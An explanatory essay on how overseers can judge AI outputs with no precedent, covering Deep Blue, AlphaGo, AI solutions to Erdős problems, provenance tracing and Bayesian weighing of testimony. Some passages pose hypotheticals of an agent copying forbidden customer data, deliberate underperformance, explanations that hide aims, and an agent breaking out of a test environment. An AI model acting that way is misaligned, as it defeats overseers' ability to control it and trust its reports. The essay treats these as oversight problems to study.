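# Interpreting AI outputs that have no precedent

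## What makes an AI output hard to interpret

Interpreting an AI output means working out whether it is right, how the system produced it, and what it indicates about the system. People mostly do this by comparing it with things they have seen before, as a programmer recognises a fault they have met many times. Comparison fails when an AI system produces a proof, design, plan or action that resembles nothing its overseers have met and understood. An *overseer* is a person or team responsible for judging what an AI system produces and acting on that judgement. An *output* is anything the system produces that the overseer can observe, including text, designs and actions taken through software, such as deleting a file.

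The difficulty is older than today's systems. Two board-game moves, nineteen years apart, caught experts out in opposite directions.

### Deep Blue in 1997, AlphaGo in 2016

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a six-game rematch in New York against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He was winning the first game when Deep Blue, on its 44th turn, made a rook move that lost at once. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, explains in Foo's radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014) that the program had been calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible when a bug made it switch to another at the last second. In the popular version of the story, Kasparov's team could find no reason for the move, decided that the machine must have calculated a forced loss many moves ahead, and convinced Kasparov that it could search far deeper than it really could.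 The statistician Nate Silver spread this version in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, and added that the shock cost Kasparov the match.

Some parts of this story are much better supported than others. The bug is well established. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief architect, described it in his book ten years before Silver did. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first called the random move nonsense, but took that back when another poster copied out Hsu's pages. The account of the overnight misreading also predates Silver's. In *Behind Deep Blue*, a 2002 review of Hsu's book, ianb104 relays that Kasparov's team worked all night and concluded that the machine had seen a very deep mate. Campbell, however, only heard about that session from others.

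The move's effect on Kasparov is guesswork. Campbell calls it his theory and says he does not know whether it is true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov found the idea ridiculous. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) summarises Kasparov's own book, in which he dismisses the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do when they are in a lost position. Kasparov has reasons to say so after being beaten, but nobody has produced evidence against his account.

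By his own account, it was the second game that shook Kasparov, but retellings often confuse it with the first. In game one, a bug made Deep Blue play a random move. In game two, it declined to take material and instead played a quiet bishop move that stopped his counterplay. TIME suggests that the random move may have been the one that made Kasparov suspect cheating. Klint Finley, writing for Wired, likewise attributes to the bug a move that a grandmaster had praised for "defending while ahead". But Deep Blue was losing when it played the faulty move, so the grandmaster must have been praising a different one.

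Observers made the opposite mistake with AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game, in a largely open area on the right of the board, resembled a standard move called a shoulder hit but was farther from the edge than players normally put it. A commenter in *what was so great about move 37* says the experts on air went from "misclick", to not understanding, to "this is known to be bad", and finally to acceptance. Bailey (2017) writes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that Lee took about fifteen minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game and the match.

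Winning does not prove that the move was good, since a strong player can win after a weak move. Opinion shifted because professionals studied the position and came to understand the stone's effect. This can take time. Google's own account of the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), says an early move in game five looked like a mistake "but could have been" a creative new idea, and does not settle which it was.

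### Some terms

A *precedent* is an earlier, understood case similar enough to guide the judgement of a new one. Whether an output has one depends on who is interpreting it. Hsu's team had seen a smaller version of Deep Blue give away a pawn in a training game for no chess reason, and had traced this to a fault in how the program handled its clock. When Deep Blue made the rook move, they recognized the fault and fixed it that night. Kasparov's analysts had never seen the fault, so they had no precedent for the move.

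*Out-of-distribution* means unlike the data developers used to train or test a system. For example, a program that learned to read X-rays from one hospital's machine is out of distribution when it receives images from a different machine. Precedent depends on the overseer's experience rather than the system's, so an unprecedented output need not come from an out-of-distribution input. AlphaGo played Move 37 in an ordinary Go position of the kind it had met in training, but the humans had nothing to compare the move with.

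A *trusted baseline* is a model, person or test condition whose behaviour people understand well enough to use as a comparison. The grandmaster John Nunn used one in his 1997 notes on game two, which Friedel (2014) reprints in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*. Nunn observed that most chess programs, including the commercial programs Fritz and Hiarcs, readily took the material where Deep Blue did not. The comparison showed that Deep Blue's play was unusual for a computer of the time, but it could not explain why Deep Blue played that way.

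Two more terms describe evidence from inside a modern system. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, such as the intermediate steps of a sum. *Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. A researcher might look for a pattern in them that accompanies false statements.

### Three questions that people run together

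An overseer who sees a strange output can ask whether it is correct, what process produced it, and what it shows about the system's aims. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others.

Kasparov accepted that the bishop move in game two of his 1997 match against Deep Blue was strong, but he disputed where it had come from. He alleged that a human grandmaster had intervened, which IBM denied. If he had been right, the move would have been just as good, but the match would have been a fraud.

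An AI system's aims can be unclear even when we know whether its output is correct and how it was produced. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a slow program and forbids it to open the customer database. The agent returns a program that does run twice as fast, but its records show that it copied customer data to tune the program. The agent may have misread the rule, never received it, or noticed it and gone ahead anyway. Each possibility calls for a different fix. A wrong answer also leaves the aims unclear, because it can come from an ordinary fault or from deliberate underperformance.

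An overseer can ignore how an AI found an answer if the answer is unique and anyone can verify it, as *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (tsvibt, 2023) points out. For example, if a program returns the factors of a large number, the overseer can check them by multiplying them together. This condition is narrow, though. The essay also discusses the "X-and-only-X" problem, in which it may be easy to verify that an output has property X, but the overseer needs to know that the system optimised it for X and nothing else. Fast code, for instance, can pass every speed test and still contain a backdoor.

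### Five readings of a strange output

A *reading* is one candidate explanation of an output. Five cover most cases.

An *artefact* is an apparent finding that comes from the measuring instrument or the test setup rather than the system. "Misclick" was a reading of this kind, since a human assistant was placing AlphaGo's stones and could have put one on the wrong point. Kasparov's charge that Deep Blue had human help was another. An *error* is the system's own mistake, caused by a software fault, as with Deep Blue's rook, or by bad reasoning. *Recall or imitation* means that the system is reproducing something that already exists, perhaps something obscure. Deep Blue's first nine moves in game two came from a stored library of openings, so any insight in them belonged to the grandmasters who compiled it. A *real advance* is correct and new. An *unwanted aim* means that the output reflects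 *misalignment*, in which the system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers or users did not want.

| Reading | What the overseer does | Cost of adopting it wrongly | Cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Repairs the setup and runs the test again | Throws away a true signal | Blames or credits the system for something it did not do |
| Error | Corrects it and looks for others like it | Discards a good result, or files a deliberate act as a bug | Builds on something false, or sees depth in a fault |
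| Recall or imitation | Finds the original and judges the output by it | Underrates what the system can do | Overrates it, and denies someone credit |
| Real advance | Has others verify it, then uses it | Relies on a result that fails later | Loses the result and keeps an outdated view of the system |
| Unwanted aim | Restricts the system's access, keeps the records, searches for the same conduct elsewhere | Gives up a useful system and makes the next alarm less credible | Leaves the system free to continue |

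More than one interpretation of an output can be correct. The agent that sped up the program may have found a real advance in code optimisation while also showing an unwanted aim, and an overseer who stops at the first interpretation could miss the second. Some misinterpretations also do more harm than others, and how much more depends on what the system can access. Someone who mistakes a chess program's fault for genius loses at most a match. For an agent with access to a company's network, mistaking a deliberate act for a bug could be the most harmful mistake in the table. It is also an easy mistake to make, because most strange behaviour in software really is a bug. How much weight to give that base rate is a question for probability theory.

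An overseer who cannot yet choose between interpretations of an output can still take steps that make sense under several of them, such as keeping the full records. Fixing the fault before anyone has copied the evidence is sensible if the output was an error but harmful if it was anything else.

### Why precedents run out

Kasparov came to the 1997 match against Deep Blue with precedents from weaker machines. According to Greengard, he had traps that computers always fell for, and he set one in game two. Deep Blue avoided it and played something very good. Kasparov then had no idea which of his old assumptions still held, and he began to overestimate the machine. Deep Blue blundered late in the game, but he resigned in a position that he might have saved because, as Collins summarises his account, he was not looking for chances that he thought a computer would have spotted. His precedents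 had made Deep Blue look predictable, and once he dropped them he had no sense of where it was weak.

One reason more capable systems are harder to interpret is that they increasingly work on problems where few people, or none, have results of their own to compare. In Go, the strongest commentator's word is normally final because nobody present can correct it, but it publicly proved unreliable during game two of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

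The other reason is that the system itself changes. tsvibt argues that when a mind gains new ideas, some of them alter how its existing parts work together, so an observer's once-correct understanding stops being valid. People often understand another mind by running a rough counterpart of its thought in their own heads, which works between humans because they share so much background. If the other mind's background shifts, the counterpart gives wrong answers even about parts that have not changed, much as an old line of code behaves differently after someone rewrites a function it calls. The essay makes a conceptual argument without measurements, and it is about minds that go far beyond human understanding, but the same mechanism applies in less extreme cases. For example, when a new version of a model has learned to use a search tool, last year's observations of what it does when stuck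 are already a poor guide.

Capable AI systems do build up one kind of precedent, a track record. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing its next prediction, even though many such systems remain opaque. This seems right for AlphaFold, whose outputs are all of one kind and can be checked in the laboratory. The same reasoning applies poorly to a general-purpose agent, whose next output may be a legal argument or a change to a server, because a thousand good answers to earlier requests are weak evidence about a type of action the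 agent has never taken before.

### When the source may be unreliable

Deep Blue's designers wrote its goal into the program, so an odd move raised technical questions but no doubts about its goal. Developers of present-day language models shape their systems' aims indirectly, through training, and cannot simply look up the result. An overseer can ask the model why it acted as it did, or read its chain of thought, but both are outputs of the system whose aims are in doubt. A model with nothing to hide would give a harmless explanation, but so might one with something to hide, which makes the explanation much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

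The 1997 match raised a small version of this problem, with IBM as the source whose word was in doubt. Kasparov suspected the company and asked for the machine's logs, which it held and refused to release. Albert Silver (2014) notes in *Komodo 8* that IBM released the complete logs in 2000. They show that the search behind the disputed bishop move was unremarkable. Looking ten half-moves ahead, the program preferred the greedy queen move and rated it at 0.55 of a pawn. One half-move deeper, the queen move's rating fell to 0.32 and the bishop move scored 0.37, so the program switched.

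To answer anyone who suspected IBM of doctoring the file, Hyatt gave the same position to his own program, Crafty. It also began with the queen move, found the problem with it after six seconds, and changed to a bishop move. An independent program could check the choice because a chess position contains everything needed to judge a move. No second program can check a language model's motives in the same way, so the overseer has to find other evidence that the model could not easily have influenced, either in its activations or in how its behaviour varies when the circumstances change.

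## Finding out whether the output is really new

An overseer who does not recognise an output should first find out whether somebody else does. Kasparov's analysts knew of no precedent for Deep Blue's rook move, but the machine's engineers recognised an old bug. Looking for a precedent usually takes less work than checking a proof line by line or examining a model's activations, and finding one changes what is left to explain. For example, if a proof has been in a journal since 1977, the overseer does not need a theory of machine creativity to explain it.

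### New to whom?

The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has ever had it before. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion applies this distinction to machine learning and points out that anything historically new must also be new to whoever or whatever produced it.

For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of psychological novelty is absence from the training data. So "new" can mean new to the overseer, new to the training data or new to history, and people easily confuse these meanings. For example, a proof can astonish the overseer even though it is in the training data. If it isn't in the training data, it may still have appeared in a journal that was never scanned, in which case the system worked it out independently but wasn't the first to do so.

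Novelty also comes in degrees. Ratti argued in 2020 that machine learning in molecular biology only adds new models to families that biologists already have. He says it cannot change their basic concepts, because they need those concepts to label the data and judge the results. Champion replies that labelling a thing is not the same as explaining it. Researchers trained one network on the labelled locations of earthquake aftershocks, and it predicted these locations far better than existing theory did. By studying the network's predictions, the researchers identified three physical quantities that account for nearly all of the variation in those predictions.

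Another of Champion's cases shows how an output can be partly new. Krenn and colleagues wrote a program that searched for arrangements of optical parts that entangle photons. They expected two crystals to give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but the program returned a design with ten. They found that the design relied on a technique that physicists had used since 1991, but never for this purpose. An overseer should therefore search earlier work for an output's components as well as for the whole output.

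### Searching the literature

A literature search starts from a statement of the output, such as a theorem or a design, and returns earlier works for a person to compare with it. The hard part is guessing the words an earlier author would have used.

The problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős have become the main testing ground. He posed thousands of them, scattered over many papers and letters, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that the site's label "open" roughly means at least one professional looked online for a solution and did not find it. They gave the open problems to OpenAI's GPT-5 and told it to search the internet for solutions. It found published solutions to ten.

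Human searchers had missed them for ordinary reasons. The paper that settles Problem 515 proves a more general result in different terminology and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The answer to Problem 1043 appears in a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. For Problem 750, GPT-5 found partial progress in a paper about a slightly different question and supplied the short step that connects the two questions, which no keyword search could have done. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, but the model sometimes overstated partial progress, so someone still has to read what the search returns.

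### The October 2025 announcement

Sellke announced the finds accurately, as solutions to problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes the post, which Weil later deleted, and Bloom's reply that it was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder reports that "open" on Bloom's site only means that Bloom does not know of a solution.

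Some of the criticism was also wrong. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 for references, and it gave them some. The output was fine, but Weil described it wrongly.

Later mistakes involved proofs that models had written themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of Problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025 and described it as the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the problem himself. Barreto had now been mistaken twice, and he asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully. *Notes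 on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In response, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began to report when a literature search had found no earlier solution, which Sawhney and Sellke call a "soft certificate" that none is in print. When Barreto and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 in January 2026, a forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier sources for supposedly new AI results, searched for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports this search and adds that an earlier solution could still exist. Tao says there might not be one because Erdős had misstated the problem, and a sensible version had existed for only a few months.

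Counts of new results tend to shrink as people keep searching the literature. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems marked open. In early February they reported 5 apparently new solutions and 8 that were already in the literature. They had just reclassified Problem 935 as a rediscovery. By August, Quanta Magazine gave the figures as 4 and 9. The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

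A community wiki now sorts AI contributions by what was already in print. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the wiki's entries up to 30 June 2026. For 57 problems, AI worked with little human help and nobody has found comparable literature. For another 24, somebody found comparable literature afterwards. So of 81 results that looked new at first, about three in ten had some precedent. This fraction is rough because the wiki includes partial and unverified results and its categories overlap, but further searching can only raise it for those 81.

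Another remedy is to choose the problems before the AI runs. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark for which Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, judging them by interest and difficulty. Every system gets the same 68 problems and the same budget of $300 per problem, so nobody can pick out the successes afterwards. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A forgotten solution could still exist, but that is less likely for problems that an expert on the collection has examined and found hard.

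### Looking in the training data

Even a thorough literature search leaves open whether the system remembered a result or rediscovered it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had this problem when they asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. The model first gave a wrong answer, supported by a series of faulty arguments, one of which cited an online discussion that did not exist. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant proof of a lower bound, and they then showed on their own that the bound was exact. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper when asked from scratch.

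*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* concludes that the model had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without recognising its source. That is probably right, but the proof rests on a classical theorem that someone else might also have used, so an identical argument does not rule out rediscovery. The false starts prove little either way, because a system can also make them while reconstructing something it has half memorised.

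One way to check whether an output is new is to match it against the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Its index, infini-gram, is a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that begin there. For the text "to be or not to be", the sorted positions are 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. The two places where "to be" begins, 5 and 1, are next to each other, so a program can find both by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. Searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 halvings.

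*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how OLMoTrace finds parts of an output that appear verbatim in the training text. OLMoTrace splits the output into tokens and, from each token that starts a word, looks for the longest stretch with an exact match. It trims any stretch that ends partway through a word and discards any that lies inside a longer match. For a short biography of Celine Dion, the matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in". OLMoTrace then shows the user the matching passages and the documents that contain them.

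A match proves that the words were in the training data, but common phrases match by chance, and the model may have learned the fact elsewhere. Paraphrase is a bigger weakness. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. Above 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke the match into fragments that many documents share. The tool would presumably also miss a proof rewritten in different notation.

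The method also needs the training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models, but most leading developers do not publish theirs, so an outside overseer can only search public text and hope that it overlaps with the training data. A system with a search tool may also have read the source just before answering. This would appear in the transcript, the record of its actions and what they returned, but not in an index of training data.

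### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much a training example contributed to an output, whether or not they share any words. It asks how the output's probability would change if the example had counted for slightly more in training. For an example z, the estimate is

influence(z) = −∇log p(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss, or error, on the example z, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in the model's parameters along which a quantity rises fastest. Giving z more weight shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹∇L(z). The matrix H describes how the total training loss curves, and so how sharply it rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. The example's score is the dot product of this shift and ∇log p(output). A positive score means that the shift makes the output more likely, so the example helped to produce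 it, and a negative score means that the shift makes the output less likely.

The calculation uses the model's parameters and the output to rank the training examples. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, and researchers have to approximate it. *TRAK* (2023) presents a related method for large models and describes a way to test such rankings. Researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, pick out the facts it gets right only after that training, and check whether the method retrieves the abstracts that state those facts.

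*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the technique to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages were often related to the output by theme rather than wording, so influence functions can find paraphrases that string matching misses. But influence fell almost to zero when a passage gave the key phrases in the opposite order. The scores also estimate the effect of small changes around one trained model, and may not predict what would happen if developers removed an example and retrained. When thousands of examples each contribute a little, the ranking cannot show whether the model combined them into something new. Like text matching, the method requires access to the training data.

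### Statistical strangeness

A tempting shortcut is to skip the search and ask how improbable the output was. The usual measure is *surprisal*, defined as

s(output) = −log₂ p(output)

and counted in bits. Suppose a model writes two words, giving the first a probability of 1/2 and the second, after the first, a probability of 1/8. The output has probability 1/16 and a surprisal of 4 bits, which is the 1 bit of the first word plus the 3 bits of the second.

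An output can be improbable without being new. If someone asks a model for a random seven-digit number, every possible answer has a surprisal of about 23 bits, and none of them is a discovery. All long outputs are improbable. Even a dull sentence of 20 words at 2 bits each has a probability of about one in a trillion. A new proof, on the other hand, may consist entirely of likely steps. Tao describes the solution to Problem 728 as largely in line with other cases of AI applying existing methods.

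High probability does not show that something is familiar, either. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained image models on photographs of things like dogs and trucks, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs of the kind they had trained on. This result undermines the use of low likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

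A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable single run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a surprisal of about 15 bits. Any particular run with ten tails has a surprisal of about 47 bits. Yet 100 heads would be a startling result, because there is only one such run and about 17 trillion with ten tails. House-number pictures are a little like the run of heads because they are smooth and simple.

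Later researchers found two corrections that helped. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second model on noisy copies of the data, so that it learned mainly the background patterns, and compared the two models' likelihoods. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models*, adjusted the score for how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the image. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, then showed that even a perfect model can misjudge which images are unusual. For continuous data such as images, likelihood is a density, which depends on the scale used to record the data, so changing the scale can reverse which of two images looks stranger. Text has true probabilities, so it avoids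 this problem, but it still has the one with the coin.

Scores based on distance from known examples can do better when someone has a list of what is known. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) tested a system on 15 concepts it had been taught and 15 it had not, and repeated the test with eight different draws. A separate detector that compared each query with the stored concepts reached an AUROC of 0.966. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random new item as newer than a random known one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's stated confidence scored 0.618. The probability it assigned to "yes, I know" scored 0.292, worse than guessing, because the model gave that answer for invented concepts as readily as for real ones. The experiment was small, and the detector could only identify what was missing from its own store of concepts, whereas nobody has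 such a store for history as a whole.

### What a match or a failed search supports

Finding a source for an output is evidence that the system recalled or imitated it. The evidence is stronger if the two share something arbitrary, such as odd notation or a mistake, and if the system could have read the source. Finding a source does not show that the output is correct, since published work can be wrong, or what the system was trying to do. For example, if an agent breaks out of a test environment with a trick from a published security article, finding the article shows where the trick came from but not why the agent used it.

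Failing to find an earlier source is weak evidence that a result is new. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a source if one existed. An overseer can estimate this likelihood by running the same search on similar results whose sources are known but hidden from the searcher. A computer-checked proof does not help establish novelty, because it only certifies that the result is true.

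An earlier solution to a famous problem is also less likely to go unnoticed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and that the proof used ideas from a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to it. An earlier counterexample would have been big news, so not knowing of one was good evidence that there was none. By contrast, Erdős's own answer to Problem 333 was in print for 48 years and hardly anyone noticed it.

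## How much prior expectations should count

When a literature search finds no precedent for an output, the overseer has to judge it partly by what they already believed. Those beliefs are often sound, since most strange behaviour in software comes from bugs and most amateur proofs of famous conjectures are wrong. But real advances and hidden aims are rare, so an overseer who always chooses the usual explanation will miss them all. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives how much a piece of evidence should change the overseer's expectations.

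### Bayes' rule in odds form

A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a reading before considering the new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is under one reading than under another. Bayes' rule combines them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an overseer thinks a strange result has a one in five chance of being a real advance and is otherwise an error. The prior odds of an advance are 1 to 4. The overseer then runs a test that real advances pass 90 percent of the time and errors pass 30 percent of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 percent. If errors passed as often as advances did, a pass would leave the odds at 1 to 4, however demanding the test looked.

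This works when the overseer knows how often each kind of result passes. It is harder when the evidence is someone's word, because the likelihood ratio then depends on the source's reliability, and a surprising claim may itself be a reason to doubt the source. Philosophers and mathematicians worked on this problem in the eighteenth century while debating miracles.

### Hume, Price and Laplace

In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume considers a witness who reports seeing a dead man come back to life. He asks which is less likely, that the event happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and rejects the less likely possibility. People often lie and make mistakes, whereas uniform experience counts against anyone returning from the dead, so Hume rejects the report.

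Philosophers still disagree about how strong Hume's claim was. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’*, calls both the interpretation and the assessment of the argument highly controversial. Rockwood, in *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume’s Argument Against Miracles*, distinguishes a version in which past experience is strong evidence against the miracle from one in which it is decisive. In Bayesian terms, the first gives the miracle a tiny prior and the second gives it a prior of zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so someone with that prior can never learn that they were wrong. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, objects that any decent theory of evidence must allow testimony to establish even a resurrection, although applying the theory should lead to disbelief in most or all actual cases.

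Richard Price, the minister who had published Thomas Bayes's work posthumously, replied to Hume in 1767. He pointed out that the odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet everyone believes an ordinary report of the winning number. He also imagined a newspaper that prints mostly uncommon events and gets two stories in three right. A reader who follows Hume would reject every story, because each event is rarer than a false report, even though most of the stories are true. Price concluded that an event's improbability does not in itself make testimony about it less reliable.

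Pierre-Simon Laplace showed in 1814 that this is true in some cases and badly wrong in others. Someone draws one of 1,000 numbers from an urn, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces number 79. The chance that 79 came up and the witness reported it truthfully is 1/1000 × 9/10, or 9/10,000. The chance that a different number came up (999/1000), the witness lied (1/10), and the lie happened to be 79 out of the 999 false numbers (1/999) is 1/10,000. The truthful report is nine times as probable as the false one, so the listener should be 90 percent sure of 79, as Price would have said.

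Now suppose the witness has bet on 79 and, when lying, would name it one time in nine. The false story's probability rises to 111/10,000, and the listener should be only 7.5 percent sure that 79 was drawn. In Laplace's last version, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness announces white. A witness who sees a black ball and lies about it can only say "white", so the false story's probability is 999/10,000, and the listener should be less than 1 percent sure that the ball was white. In every version, the reported event had a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the witness lied equally often. The answers differ because a lying witness was much more likely to say "white" than to say "79".

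Price had considered almost the same urn and got a different answer. He said that if a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports a black ball, the odds are nine to one that it is black, even if it came from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. Laplace's method gives one chance in twelve. In 1,000 draws, about ten balls are black and the witness correctly reports nine of them, but also misreports 99 of the 990 white balls as black.

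Price and Laplace meant different things by "wrong once in ten times." Price's figure for the newspaper is the share of its surprising stories that turn out to be true, so it already tells us how likely such a story is to be true. Laplace's figure is the share of all draws that the witness reports correctly. An AI system's benchmark score is the same kind of figure as Laplace's. A model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly may still be wrong most of the time when it claims something extraordinary, and the overseer can only find out by counting how many of its earlier extraordinary claims were true.

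Laplace thought we could believe even improbable things. If we saw a hundred dice all land on the same face, he wrote, we should first examine the circumstances and ask other people what they saw, to rule out hallucination or trickery. After that, we should accept that it happened.

### Judging a claim and its source together

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann turned this kind of reasoning into a general model. A source is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener doesn't know which. A reliable source asserts the claim exactly when it is true. An unreliable one asserts it with some fixed probability a, whether or not it is true. If h is the prior probability of the claim and r is the prior probability that the source is reliable, then after the source asserts the claim

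P(claim is true) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

P(source is reliable) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Suppose a program has 10,000 files and one of them contains a fault. The overseer has a private log showing that the fault is in one of 1,000 files, all equally likely and including file 417. The prior probability that file 417 is faulty is therefore 1 in 1,000. The overseer consults an AI system that has not seen the log. The overseer thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the system is reliable.

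The overseer first asks, "Is the fault in file 417?" An unreliable system would say yes half the time. If the system says yes, the probability that the fault is in file 417 rises only to about 1.9 percent, and the overseer's trust in the system falls from 90 percent to about 1.8 percent. In 10,000 such consultations, there would be about nine in which the system is reliable and the fault really is in file 417. There would be about 500 in which the system is unreliable and says yes anyway, so a yes almost always comes from an unreliable system.

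Now suppose the overseer had asked, "Which file contains the fault?" An unreliable system would pick from all 10,000 files, so it would name file 417 only once in 10,000 times. If the system names file 417, the probability that the claim is true rises to about 98.9 percent, and so does the probability that the system is reliable. In 10,000 consultations, reliable systems still correctly name file 417 about nine times, but unreliable ones now name it only about 0.1 times.

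The claim and its prior probability are the same in both versions. The second answer is credible because it would be very hard to guess. The report multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by h/a, where h is the claim's prior probability and a is the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim. Trust in the source therefore rises if h is greater than a and falls if h is smaller.

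Detail alone doesn't justify this kind of trust. A made-up reference with a volume and page number is hard to guess, but that exact reference was also very unlikely to exist, so h and a are both tiny. In the example, the system gained trust because it named a file that matched the log it had never seen. Without the log, all 10,000 files would have been equally likely, h and a would have been equal, and naming file 417 would have left trust at 90 percent. The overseer should then believe the answer to about the same degree, as Laplace's listener did with number 79.

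In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, McGrew (2025) objects that this model defines reliability too strictly. It counts a source as reliable only if the source never errs, and hardly any real source deserves a high probability of that. She also objects that unreliable sources don't answer at random. Someone with poor eyesight who is trying to tell the truth will still be right more often than chance, and the single number *a* has to cover both the source's abilities and the number of answers available.

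The second objection matters a lot for language models, because their mistakes tend to be plausible. If file 417 is called "payment_errors" and the fault concerns payments, a system that is guessing might choose it one time in twenty. The probability that the claim is true is then only about 15 percent, instead of 98.9. Like Laplace's witness with a bet, the system had a reason to give that answer whether or not it was true. So before treating an exact answer as strong evidence, an overseer should ask what a fluent guesser would have said.

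McGrew's own model starts from the probability that the witness is telling the truth on this occasion. She uses it to show that a report can be good evidence for its content even while it lowers trust in the witness. Suppose one witness says that ticket 1 won a fair lottery with 100 tickets, and a second, who has not heard the first, says ticket 2 won. Each has a 75 percent chance of telling the truth. After the first report, the probability that ticket 2 won is about 0.25 percent. The second report raises it to about 43 percent, and lowers the probability that the second witness is telling the truth from 75 percent to about 43 percent. Similarly, an overseer may have good reason to look into a bizarre claim from an AI system even though the claim has lowered their confidence in the system.

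Agreement between independent sources can restore the lost trust. Suppose three separate systems, each 90 percent likely to be reliable, answer yes to the question about file 417. On Bovens and Hartmann's model, the claim's probability rises from 1.9 percent after the first yes to about 27 percent after the second and 87 percent after the third, and trust in the first system recovers to about 83 percent. Three runs of one model would not be independent in this way, because they share whatever training led to the first answer, so their agreement may be little more evidence than a single answer.

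### Applying the rule to motives

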